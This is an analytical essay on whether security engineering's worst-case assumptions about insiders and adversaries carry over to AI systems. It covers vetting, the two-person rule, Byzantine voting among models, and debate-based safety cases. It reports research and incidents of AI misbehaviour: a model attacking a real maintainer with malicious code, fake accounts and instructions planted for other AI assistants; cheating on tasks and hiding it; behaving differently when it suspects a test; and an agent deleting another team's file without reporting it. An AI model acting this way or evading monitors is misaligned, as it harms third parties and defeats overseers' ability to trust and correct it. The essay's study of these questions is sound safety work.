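If vetting cuts each officer's risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000, the pair's risk falls from 1 in 1 million to 1 in 25 million. Because the pair's risk falls 25-fold when each officer's falls only fivefold, the two-person rule makes vetting more valuable rather than unnecessary.

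The officers may not be independent, because they train together, share the same pressures and can persuade each other. In 2014 the Air Force suspended more than 90 launch officers at one base in Montana over cheating in proficiency tests, including some who had known about it and said nothing. Cheating in a test is very different from an unauthorised launch, but the case shows that colleagues do not always report one another.

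Two-person control is affordable because it covers few tasks. If an organisation requires a second person for 2 per cent of its work, its labour costs rise by about 2 per cent. If it required one for everything, they would double. After Edward Snowden, a contractor, copied large numbers of NSA files in 2013, the agency extended two-person control to some of its system administrators' tasks, but not to all its staff. The nuclear and computer security fields both broadly assume hostility where a single bad act could be disastrous, and rely on assessed trustworthiness for most other work.

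### From human insiders to AI insiders

Some security specialists now want to treat AI systems like employees with access to secrets, as Google DeepMind does when it plans for an untrusted insider. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) defines an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and suggests that the definition also covers AI if "person" is changed to "entity". Martin used to run the British government agency that advised on protecting national infrastructure, and Mercer is a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute.

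They find that much of what specialists know about human insiders also applies to AI systems. Both can do harm through access that an organisation gave them, and both tend to acquire more of it over time. An AI system, for example, might persuade a manager that it needs extra permissions to do its job. Both can hide what they do, and outsiders can manipulate both. Most known human insiders turned against their organisation after joining it. An AI system can also change after an organisation starts using it, because of new data, an upgrade or gradual edits to its instructions.

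The comparison is weaker for vetting. An employer can check an applicant's identity, criminal record, debts and past jobs, but Martin and Mercer say none of these checks applies directly to an AI system. They offer rough substitutes, such as the developer's published description of a model in place of a CV, and test results in place of references. They also suggest a public body could keep a record of AI systems' wrongdoing. It is unclear whether anyone could hold an AI system accountable, so the threat of punishment may not deter it. Benign intentions, one of their four criteria for trusting a person, are also harder to define for an AI system.

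An employer can test an AI system thousands of times without tiring it, which is an advantage over human candidates. But failing to find a problem doesn't show that none exists, as the Anderson panel said of its testers.

Martin and Mercer acknowledge that many practices in the field they borrow from have little evidence behind them, and that specialists still struggle to predict which people will become insiders. Their cases of AI insiders are also weak. In one, a language model in an experiment traded shares on inside information and hid the reason from its manager, but they accept that such behaviour can be explained without any intention to deceive. An organisation that vets AI systems the way it vets staff would therefore be using weakly tested methods on a very different kind of candidate.

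In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that the insider risk from AI models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. Their June memorandum is addressed to the US government, which now runs AI models on classified networks. An insider has authorised access and takes actions that can damage national security. They argue that AI models meet both criteria, because models now have authorised access and, in experiments, have leaked information, sabotaged work and lied about it.

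This argument does not depend on hostile goals. The official US definition of insider risk covers harm that someone does "wittingly or unwittingly", so a careless clerk who sends a secret file to the wrong address is an insider risk too. An AI model with access to secrets also qualifies, since it can make mistakes. But meeting the definition does not show how likely the harm is. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that models which misbehave in tests designed to provoke them will not necessarily do so in real use. "Indistinguishable" therefore fits the kinds of damage an AI model could do better than it fits the risk, which also depends on how often the damage happens. Three of the four authors, including Pistillo and Stix, work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for this sort of behaviour and so has an interest in more testing.

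The memorandum points out that most US programmes against insider risk refer to "a person" or to "personnel", so they may not cover AI models. The government checks each human candidate against common guidelines, continues to vet them afterwards and monitors what they do on classified networks. Pistillo and colleagues recommend three counterparts for AI models: tests that try to provoke harmful behaviour in the setting where the model will work, continuous monitoring, and controls that prevent harm even if a model gets past the tests and monitoring.

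The tests assess the model, as vetting assesses an employee, while the controls, like the two-person rule, have to work regardless of the test results. Martin and Mercer propose having AI models from different companies check one another's output, which is closer to the second officer in the two-person rule. This avoids pairing a model with a copy of itself, but the models may have learned from much of the same text, and nobody has shown that they fail independently.

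## Whether an AI system is an adversary in the sense these fields mean

Cryptographers could take for granted that enemy codebreakers existed and would adapt to a new cipher. Shannon added that it is realistic, in the long run, to assume the enemy knows the system. These reasons support assuming that an AI system has harmful goals only if the system is an adversary in the same sense. AI researchers were debating whether AI systems are adversaries in this sense long before 2026, when several of these systems attacked real targets during tests.

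### Six reasons to plan for the worst

People who plan for the worst in AI safety do so for several different reasons and often confuse them, according to Shlegeris (2021), in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*. Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had just noticed the same confusion in one of his own arguments. The essay lists six reasons:

1. Something is searching for ways to defeat the designers.
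2. Nothing is working against them, but most of the possible outcomes are bad.
3. They want a solution that works in every case, including the worst.
4. Their work would make the most difference if things were worse than they expect.
5. Many unlikely things could each go wrong, and all of them have to go right.
6. People tend to be too optimistic about their plans.

Each of the first five needs a different reply when someone says a scenario is far-fetched. Most of them have a parallel in engineering.

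| Reason | Reply to "that's far-fetched" | Closest engineering parallel |
|---|---|---|
| An opponent is searching | It would be a strange thing to do, but the opponent is looking for exactly such things | A codebreaker studying a cipher |
| Most outcomes are bad | It isn't far-fetched, so let's discuss the actual odds | A breach somewhere in a large network |
| A general solution | Perhaps, but a solution to the hard case also works in easier ones | Shannon's "pessimistic and hence safe" |
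| The most difference | Agreed, but this is where work helps most | None |
| Many small risks | Each one is unlikely, but they are still worth removing | SIFT's limit on total risk |

Mary Phuong, who later worked on Google DeepMind's control roadmap, suggested separating reasons to believe that things will go badly from reasons to focus on cases where they do. An opponent who searches for weaknesses is a reason to expect bad outcomes, while wanting a general solution is only a reason to focus on them. Shlegeris gives the example of cryptographers, who assume that someone reads every message even though they don't think this is usually true.

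The argument about making the most difference depends on how the chance *P* of avoiding disaster rises as safety research advances. If it follows an S-shaped logistic curve, the slope is *P*(1 − *P*), which is 0.25 when *P* is 50 per cent and about 0.01 when *P* is 1 or 99 per cent. The same small advance therefore helps about 25 times as much in the middle as near either end. Someone who expects things to go well should work on cases that are worse than expected, where *P* is closer to 50 per cent. For a pessimist, the same reasoning favours cases that are better than expected, which is an argument against planning for the worst. The argument leaves out how many other people are already working on each case.

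### The AI system and the process that trains it

Shlegeris's most important distinction is between a misaligned AI system and the training that might produce one. Developers usually train a model with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which makes many small changes to the model's internal numbers, each meant to improve its score on the training task.

Suppose an AI system has ten ways to get past its developers' checks, and the developers close nine. A misaligned system that can find the tenth will still get through, so the developers have gained almost nothing.

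Training is different because, as Shlegeris writes, "SGD isn't trying to kill you". If training has 100 equally likely results, ten of which are misaligned systems, and developers rule out nine of those ten, the chance of getting a misaligned system falls from 10 per cent to 1 in 91, or about 1.1 per cent. The risk from training depends on how common the bad results are, whereas a hostile system needs only one gap.

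Some researchers argue that most of the goals training could produce are bad. They may be right, but supporting that claim requires evidence about how common such goals are, and the behaviour of codebreakers doesn't provide it.

### Does training think back?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that AI developers need the "security mindset" of computer security experts, who habitually ask how a design could fail. His argument doesn't require an adversary. In MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue, one character explains that the adversary matters less than the optimisation. A strong search for a particular result can push a system into states its designers never imagined, even if nobody wishes them harm.

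Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, which sets out Yudkowsky's case at length, gives the example of AIXI, a theoretical AI design by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI chooses the actions that will bring it the largest reward signal. Hutter imagined that its creators would control the signal and use it to train AIXI to behave as they wished. Nick Hay, a student of Hutter's, pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by taking control of the signal from its creators. In doing so, it would be neither malfunctioning nor acting out of ill will.

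Arbital also compares ciphers with bridges. A bridge builder has to show that

there is a design that stands up

while a cryptographer has to show that

there is a design for which *every* attack fails

The cryptographer's claim is harder to establish, because however many attacks fail, the next may succeed. Developers who expect a reward-maximising AI system to earn its reward by being helpful are in a similar position, because they are claiming that no other available action would earn more.

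This supports careful design, but AIXI is weak evidence about real systems. Nobody can build it, because it would need unlimited computing power. It also has reward as its goal by definition, while training a model with rewards doesn't necessarily give it that goal. Arbital also accepts that an AI system should not be an adversary if everything goes right, though it calls this "a large 'if'".

In 2023 the AI researcher Quintin Pope objected that training is not an intelligent adversary. If a security product blocks 99 per cent of new attacks, attackers will study it and soon find attacks that it doesn't block. But Pope considered a training method that produces good values 99 per cent of the time very close to a full solution, because training will not change in order to defeat it. Chatbots do face adversaries, but these are users who write prompts to make them break their rules.

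Pope conceded that a security mindset would be appropriate once a misaligned AI system existed, because the system would reason against the people trying to control it. Pope wanted researchers to avoid creating such a system in the first place. Yudkowsky wants that too, but thinks it is much harder than Pope does.

*Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* replies to this kind of objection. Superintelligence here means an AI system that learns far better than people do. Its developers rely on safety assumptions, for example that their training data teaches only good behaviour. If an assumption is false, a better learner is more likely to discover that it is false, or to learn something that follows from its being false. The developers would then be safer with a worse learner, but they are trying to build the best one they can. The essay calls this conflict adversarial even though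 nobody intends harm.

Suppose that developers reward an AI programmer for code that works well and penalise it for security flaws. If it writes a flaw that they can't detect, they will give it full reward and so teach it to write undetectable flaws. The essay also describes an experiment in which the biologist Michael Wade repeatedly selected groups of insects that had few adults. This led adults in some groups to eat more eggs and larvae, but it did not produce insects that limited their own breeding.

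A commenter objected that false assumptions can be dangerous even if the system never discovers them, as in a badly designed nuclear reactor. An intelligent system might also discover a false assumption and do nothing about it, or tell its developers. The essay's author answered that the assumptions in question are about how the learning system works. This answer addresses the reactor example but not the possibility that the system would tell its developers.

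Even if the reply succeeds, training becomes adversarial only if a safety assumption is false. The essay argues separately that some assumption very likely will be false, because people understand so little about how a superintelligence would work. That forecast may be correct, but security engineering provides no evidence for it.

### Where the hostility comes from

Pope and Yudkowsky therefore agree that developers should use worst-case reasoning about an AI system that is already misaligned. They disagree about how likely such a system is. For a single system, the risk is

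P(harm from misalignment) = P(misaligned) × P(harm, given misalignment)

The security precedent supports assuming that a misaligned system will look for the weakest safeguard, but it gives developers no way to determine whether their system is misaligned. Cryptographers could ignore the corresponding question of how likely an attack was, because their ciphers made attacks so unlikely to succeed.

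A cipher's designer also has no control over whether an enemy exists. Better French army ciphers would not have made Prussia less hostile. An AI system's goals, by contrast, result from its developers' choices about data, rewards and training methods, so the developers can work to reduce both the chance that the system is misaligned and the chance that safeguards fail if it is. If each chance is 10 per cent, the risk is 1 per cent. Cutting either chance to 1 per cent, through better training or better safeguards, reduces the risk to 0.1 per cent.

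Google DeepMind's control evaluations measure only the safeguards, so developers who relied entirely on these evaluations could not tell whether better training had made their model safer.

Developers can also study a model in ways that cryptographers cannot study an enemy. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed sets of tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. It also discusses the possibility that a model may recognise such tests, which weakens them. A developer can question a model as often as necessary, but if the model is misaligned, its answers may be unreliable.

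### The July incident

The clearest recent case of an AI system acting like an attacker comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. In July 2026, AISI was testing how well AI models could break into computers by having them try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the testers had deliberately left internet access on and that the usual safeguards against hacking were off.

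AISI ran the challenge 122 times, using several models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in 9 of its 43 runs, taking actions that affected real people and organisations. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, according to the institute's August report, as quoted in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project, then created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. It also planted instructions to mislead other AI coding assistants. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted. If an adversary is an agent that chooses its actions to defeat a system's protection, Mythos 5 was an adversary to that maintainer.

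It is much less clear that the AI system had harmful goals. The testers had asked it to break into something, and it attacked the maintainer to complete that task. During the run it called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were part of the exercise.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether Mythos 5 had made an honest mistake by restarting the run just before the attack, with a simulated internet. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the notes the model uses to keep track of a long task, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack every time, even with all 16. But once they had added about four, it usually said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise.

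Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. In 90 per cent of its answers to that question, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. All the invalid reasons the researchers found favoured the conclusion that let it continue. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task, though they say this is difficult to analyse. They suspect that training rewarded reasoning that led to finished tasks, even if it was unsound, but their evidence is indirect.

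When the researchers also added a section to the notes headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues are concerned that it attacked at all. But a system that wanted to harm the maintainer would have had little reason to obey in the other 22 runs, unless it was hiding its intentions. The result fits an agent reckless about finishing its task better than one hostile to people.

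The researchers then tested eight models, all from Anthropic or OpenAI, in 100 simulated hacking exercises. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and read the models' written reasoning to see why a model held back when it did.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason given for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
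| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the exercise, or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the exercise, or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the exercise, or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the exercise, or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the exercise, or harmful |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 had the same score but reasoned differently. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because an attack looked too difficult, and it might attack if attacking became easier. A model with an attack rate of zero can therefore still be willing to attack, though a model's written reasoning may not show why it acted as it did.

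The fall from 60 per cent for Mythos 5 to 0.3 per cent for its successor would be good evidence that developers can change how a model behaves, but the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the models had improved or had recognised the test. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89 per cent of its runs it stated that its tool results were fake.

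### What a cheating rate measures

In December the security company Gray Swan published a comparison of a more ordinary kind of misbehaviour, cheating to complete everyday tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the rates ranged from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

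Cheating meant tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermined it, or crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report the deletion. Nothing in this account suggests that the agent wanted to hurt the other team.

Sometimes the model has read an instruction differently from the person who wrote it. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated an experiment that told OpenAI's Astra model it was being evaluated on "your ability" to play chess. Astra used a chess program in all 20 runs and never mentioned this in its final answer. Hoang then defined "your own ability" as what the model could work out by its own thinking. In all five new runs, Astra stopped using the program and lost. If its only goal had been to win, the definition should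 not have changed its behavior. Astra's failure to mention the program in the first 20 runs is harder to excuse as a misreading of the instruction.

Clear instructions don't always stop models from cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking challenges under three sets of instructions. With the ordinary instructions, the models cheated in 33.0 per cent of runs, for instance by looking up published solutions. When the instructions listed forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant failure, the rate fell to 8.5 per cent. Eight models still passed some challenges by cheating, and stricter instructions made four models cheat more. These models can't all have misunderstood what the testers wanted.

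Cheating may still be a warning about goals. The headline of Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) quotes the view that a model that cheats on such tasks is a bigger worry when more is at stake. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, mentions some evidence for this from an August study by Anthropic, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. Concealment is another bad sign. AISI tested five leading models for cheating on hacking tasks, and Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) reports that most of them would not admit to cheating when asked.

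A high cheating rate is therefore a reason to investigate a model's goals. But it doesn't show how likely those goals are to be harmful, because an eager, careless or confused model could have the same rate as a hostile one.

### Whether AI systems adapt

Engineers are wary of estimating how likely an attack is, partly because attackers respond to defences. AI systems now show some signs of responding to oversight. When Kouremetis told models not to search the internet for answers, their cheating shifted towards probing the computers that ran the test.

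peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, describes a change that would matter more. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 per cent of runs of one test. When the researcher added a line saying that the test was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference, with a fall from 57 to 53 per cent. The researcher calls the work very tentative. It also used a single test, chosen because an earlier experiment suggested that this line would be the most revealing.

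The fall to 7 per cent has at least two possible explanations. Fable 5.2 may behave better when it infers that someone is watching, as a dishonest employee would. Or the extra line may have indicated what the testers cared about, as Hoang's definition did for Astra. In either case, the 7 per cent figure is a poor guide to what the model does when nobody mentions a test. Engineers' reason for distrusting a fixed probability therefore applies to any AI system that reacts to signs of testing, even if it has no harmful goals.

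### Applying Shannon's long-run test

Shannon expected the enemy to learn any widely used system eventually. By contrast, if training gave an AI model harmless goals, longer use doesn't by itself make them harmful, although later training or accumulated instructions might.

The chance that *some* model has harmful goals does grow as developers train more of them. Suppose that a training method succeeds 99 per cent of the time, Pope's figure for something close to a solution. If 50 models succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one is misaligned is

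1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39 per cent

Real models are not independent, because developers share methods and data and can learn from one failure before training the next model. Still, it is reasonable to expect that somebody will eventually train a misaligned system. That doesn't make any particular system likely to be misaligned, just as a breach somewhere in a network doesn't make any particular laptop suspect.

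Misbehaviour of the kind Gray Swan measures passes Shannon's test much more easily. If runs are independent, an agent that cheats at a rate of 0.8 per cent per run has a more than even chance of cheating at least once in 87 runs, and a chance of about 99.97 per cent in 1,000. At a rate of 62.8 per cent, the chance is 86 per cent in two runs. These figures apply only to tasks that offer similar opportunities to cheat. They support Rescorla's advice to assume that a model will misbehave, but they are little evidence of whether it has harmful goals.

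Serious attacks appear to be far rarer than either cheating or network breaches. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases, separate from AISI's, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' activity and found no others as serious. That is a rate of about 1 in 120 million, but most of those transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to attack anyone. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts, all from hacking tests in which Anthropic thought the model could have reached the internet, found three of the four cases, or about 1 in 47,000. In AISI's test, where Mythos 5 had internet access and a difficult target, the rate was about 1 run in 5.

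A large network that attackers probe for years is almost certain to suffer a breach, but no single base rate of misbehaviour covers every situation in which an AI system is used. An organisation can also choose a model that cheats in 0.8 per cent of runs over one that cheats in 62.8 per cent, while a network's defenders can't choose less hostile attackers. When a model cheats, it may have misread its instructions, a possibility that didn't arise when attackers stole the US government's personnel records.

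Anthropic's search may also have missed cases, because it relied on Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's usual monitoring would probably not have raised an alarm about one of the four known incidents, because the model's own reasoning made the attack look legitimate.

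## Whether the limits and low cost of the engineering assumptions carry over

Cryptographers can safely assume the worst about what an enemy knows because the enemy still lacks the key and has limited computing power, and because the assumption requires almost no extra work. Byzantine fault tolerance also sets a limit, by assuming that at most f parts are faulty. Without similar limits, assuming the worst about an AI system's goals could leave the designer with nothing to build a defence from.

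### Four copies of one model

*A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, 2025) applies the Byzantine limit directly to AI. It proposes running several AI modules side by side. Each receives the same input and suggests an action, and the system acts only if enough of them agree. For example, if four of a self-driving car's five modules classify an object on the road as a plastic bag and one classifies it as a person, the car drives on. Under the 3f + 1 rule, a system needs four modules to tolerate one that may do anything, which takes about four times the computing power of a single module.

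deVadoss and Artzt allow the modules to be copies of one model, though they prefer a mixture. Copies have the same weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it behaves. If training gave the model a harmful goal, all four copies probably have it. The number of faulty modules is then either zero or four, and never the one that the design can outvote. Adding copies doesn't help, because with seven the number is zero or seven.

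Copies can still outvote a fault that arises in only one of them, such as when one copy reads a web page containing planted instructions that the others never see. But even ordinary mistakes often affect every copy. *Post-Deterministic Distributed Systems* (2026) gives the example of three agents that monitor a network and run the same family of model. All three mistake a brief delay for broken hardware and together trigger an unnecessary switch to backup equipment.

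deVadoss and Artzt accept that their guarantee is void if one flaw affects more than f modules at once. They also warn that modules with the same flawed objective could "consistently agree on a bad decision". Their main remedy is to use models with different designs and training data, ideally from different companies.

### How different are different models?

The value of this remedy depends on how much of the risk the models share. Suppose each model has a 1 per cent chance of having harmful goals, and a vote among four fails if two or more have them.

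| Design | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| One model, no vote | 1% |
| Four copies of one model | 1% |
| Four different models, with a tenth of each one's risk from a cause common to all | 0.15% |
| Four different models, fully independent | 0.06% |

The one-tenth figure is only an illustration. Nobody has measured the real figure for goals, but researchers have measured how often different models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between one model from Google and another from the company Writer, yet the two gave the same answer on more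 than 99.8 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, so a buyer who chose both would have gained little variety.

More accurate models shared more mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend, using a measure that adjusts for accurate models agreeing more often anyway. If the trend continues, mixing models will help less as the models improve.

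Shared mistakes can make a vote worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 per cent correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but majority voting does not identify which one. If 15 models were each right 75 per cent of the time and failed independently, a majority would be right about 98 per cent of the time.

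Harmful goals may vary more between companies' models than wrong exam answers do, because each company decides for itself how its models should behave. They may also vary less, if similar training methods reward the same bad habits. Testers have found models from several companies cheating on tasks, which suggests that at least some bad habits are shared.

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), a proposal for using groups of models to approve changes to computer systems, recommends measuring how often models fail together and treating failures within one model family as highly correlated unless the data justify a lower figure. This can work for mistakes, which are frequent enough to count. But there is no comparable record of harmful goals, so a designer can't tell whether a tenth or nine tenths of the risk is shared.

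*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) makes a narrower assumption to save money. It treats a model's errors as wrong but not adversarial, so it uses 2f + 1 agents instead of 3f + 1 to tolerate f errors, or three agents instead of four to tolerate one. It calls these errors crash faults, although a crashed component gives no answer at all. Three agents are enough to outvote one wrong answer, whatever its cause, if a trusted program counts the votes. But if two of the three make the same mistake, the wrong answer wins, whether or not the agents are malicious.

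### When language models play the generals

A Byzantine design also relies on its working parts to follow the agreed procedure, and language models don't always manage this. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) asked 15 honest agents running a small language model from Meta to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50. In theory, 15 honest agents can reach agreement despite up to seven hostile ones. In one set of tests, the honest agents agreed in six of ten trials with no hostile agents, three of ten with two hostile agents, and two of ten with four.

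Anand and Pappas then added an ordinary program that discarded the six highest and six lowest proposals before the honest agents saw them. With this filter, the agents agreed in all 30 trials. Preparing for six hostile agents when there were at most four did no harm. But the hostile agents' proposals were easy to filter out because they were near 0 or 50, and nobody had told these agents about the filter. Anand and Pappas point out that a subtler adversary could get past the filter by proposing numbers within the honest agents' range.

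In a similar game, though, warning agents that others might be hostile made them less likely to agree. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) reports 600 simulations with no hostile agents, using two sizes of the Qwen3 model in groups of 4, 8 or 16. The agents had up to 50 rounds to settle on a number that one of them had started with, and they succeeded in only 41.6 per cent of runs. With the larger model, the success rate was 75.4 per cent when the instructions didn't mention hostile agents and 59.1 per cent when they warned that some might be present. When the simulations did include hostile agents, the group usually ran out of time rather than agreeing on a bad number.

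These experiments suggest that building a worst-case assumption into a program around the models may have smaller drawbacks than putting it in the models' instructions. The evidence is weak because both experiments used small models and an artificial task, and today's best models might do much better.

Some results appear to beat the 3f + 1 rule. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that groups of seven agents could still reach correct answers when six were faulty. The faulty agents seem to have been weaker models making unintended errors, not adversaries. The researchers used ten questions per task, chosen because stronger models did much better on them. One version of the method gives more weight to agents that report high confidence, which works only if the faulty agents report lower confidence.

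Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested that version with four strong models, two weaker ones and one agent that gave wrong answers and always claimed full confidence. On 30 commonsense questions, the agents' average accuracy fell from 69.0 per cent before they conferred to 14.3 per cent afterwards. In Lee and colleagues' own method, each agent judges the others' answers for itself and ignores up to three of the worst. With this method, average accuracy was 69.5 per cent both before and after, so the hostile agent did no damage, but the agents gained nothing by conferring.

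Their method relies on agents being able to recognise a good answer, and would be of little use if most of them preferred a bad one. The hostile agents in such experiments also tend to be crude. In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, for instance, Jo and Park (2025) simulated them by inserting advertisements into ordinary answers and changing numbers at random. A good result against agents like these is weak evidence that a defence would stop an attacker who studies it.

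Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, argues that the classical guarantees don't apply to language-model agents at all, because the agents' outputs vary at random, their reasoning is opaque, and the number of compromised agents can change.

Byzantine theory lets a faulty part do anything, so randomness is a problem only in the working parts. Castro and Liskov's system counts matching answers, but two honest language models may answer a question with different and equally good plans. A more serious problem is that the number of compromised agents can change. Chu cites an experiment in which a single doctored image, passed from agent to agent, compromised more than a million of them. If one compromised agent can convert others through the messages that voting requires, the designer can't rely on any fixed limit f on how many are compromised.

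### A worst case inside an estimated error rate

Cryptographers assume that an attacker has limited computing power. If computers become a thousand times faster, adding ten bits to the key restores the old margin against an exhaustive search. Nobody has a comparable measure of an AI system's ability to deceive people or escape from a sealed computer. Yet a worst-case argument about AI needs to assume some limit, because no design can withstand an adversary that can persuade any judge of anything and break out of any computer.

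In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute limit how often the system can misbehave. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs covers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. It does one or two weeks' worth of human work in about 12 hours, then sends back a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre.

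The developers train the agent through debate. Two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, and a judge, which is a model imitating human judges, decides who wins. The hope is that false claims are harder to defend than true ones, so that a system trained to win learns to be honest. The safety case then has four steps:

1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game well.
2. A system that plays well gives wrong answers in only a small fraction of cases.
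3. Continued training during use keeps that fraction below a limit, ε.
4. A system with an error rate of ε can't cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

The worst-case assumption appears only in step 4. Some errors will get past the judge, and the developers can't tell which ones or how much damage they would do. Buhl and colleagues therefore treat every error as if a maximally competent adversary had chosen it. The developers have to show that sabotaging a paper would take at least Z bad actions and that the agent can't take that many before the next reset.

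Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in each run, ε is 0.1 per cent and Z is 10. It then makes one error per run on average. If errors occur independently, the chance of ten or more in a run is about 1 in 9 million.

A hostile agent wouldn't spread its errors at random. It could behave perfectly in nine runs out of ten and take ten bad actions in the tenth. Its average error rate would be the same as if it took one bad action in every run, but it would succeed at sabotage in one run out of ten. The limit therefore has to hold within every run, not just on average. Buhl and colleagues reset the data centre partly to stop runs from coordinating. They concede that runs might still coordinate without exchanging messages, because the same underlying system, with the same weights, is at work in all of them.

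The argument also fails if one bad action is enough to do unacceptable harm. With Z equal to 1 and the same error rate, the chance of at least one error in a run is 63 per cent even if errors are independent. Buhl and colleagues accordingly restrict their case to low-stakes settings, where a few decisions can do only limited damage. Let ρ be the most that one decision can lose, and *k* the number of decisions between rounds of training. Over *T* decisions, the average loss per decision compared with an aligned system is then, up to a constant factor, at most

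ρ*k* ÷ √*T* + ρε

The ρ*k* ÷ √*T* term shrinks as the system keeps learning from its mistakes, but the ρε term remains because it comes from errors the judge never catches.

This is much milder than assuming the whole system is hostile. It credits developers with what training has achieved and assumes the worst only about the remainder. But developers have to justify ε, which nobody can yet do, and Buhl and colleagues say that current techniques can't support a strong argument of this kind. A model might hold back its best arguments during training so that training doesn't reinforce them, and they know of no reliable way to rule this out.

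Their case also assumes that the system is not "*extremely* superhuman" and therefore can't manipulate its own training in subtle ways. This limit on ability is much vaguer than a number of computing steps, and the system may become more capable as its training continues. The form of debate that Buhl and colleagues prefer does include a limit closer to the cryptographers' kind. The debater who checks an argument may need more computing power than the one who makes it, but only by a polynomial factor.

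### Trusting the wrapper but not the model

A designer can instead limit what a hostile model can reach. *AgentCrypt* (Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, developed at the bank J.P. Morgan, for AI agents that handle private records. Each database entry has a policy that determines who may read it. Suppose someone in human resources wants to send Aron's salary to Aron's manager, Alice, but the request mistakenly names a colleague, Aaron, so the agent fetches Aaron's salary. Before the agent can pass it on, a separate program encrypts the figure so that only Aaron's manager, not Alice, can read it.

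Calculations need a stricter rule, because someone can infer restricted data from an answer they are allowed to see. For example, Alice is allowed to see her own salary and Bob's, but not Charlie's. She asks for her own salary if Charlie earns more than 100,000, and for Bob's otherwise. The figure she gets back can tell her whether Charlie earns more than 100,000. AgentCrypt therefore encrypts each result so that only someone allowed to see all the data used to compute it can read it. Approved tools can relax this rule for particular calculations, such as averages across many companies.

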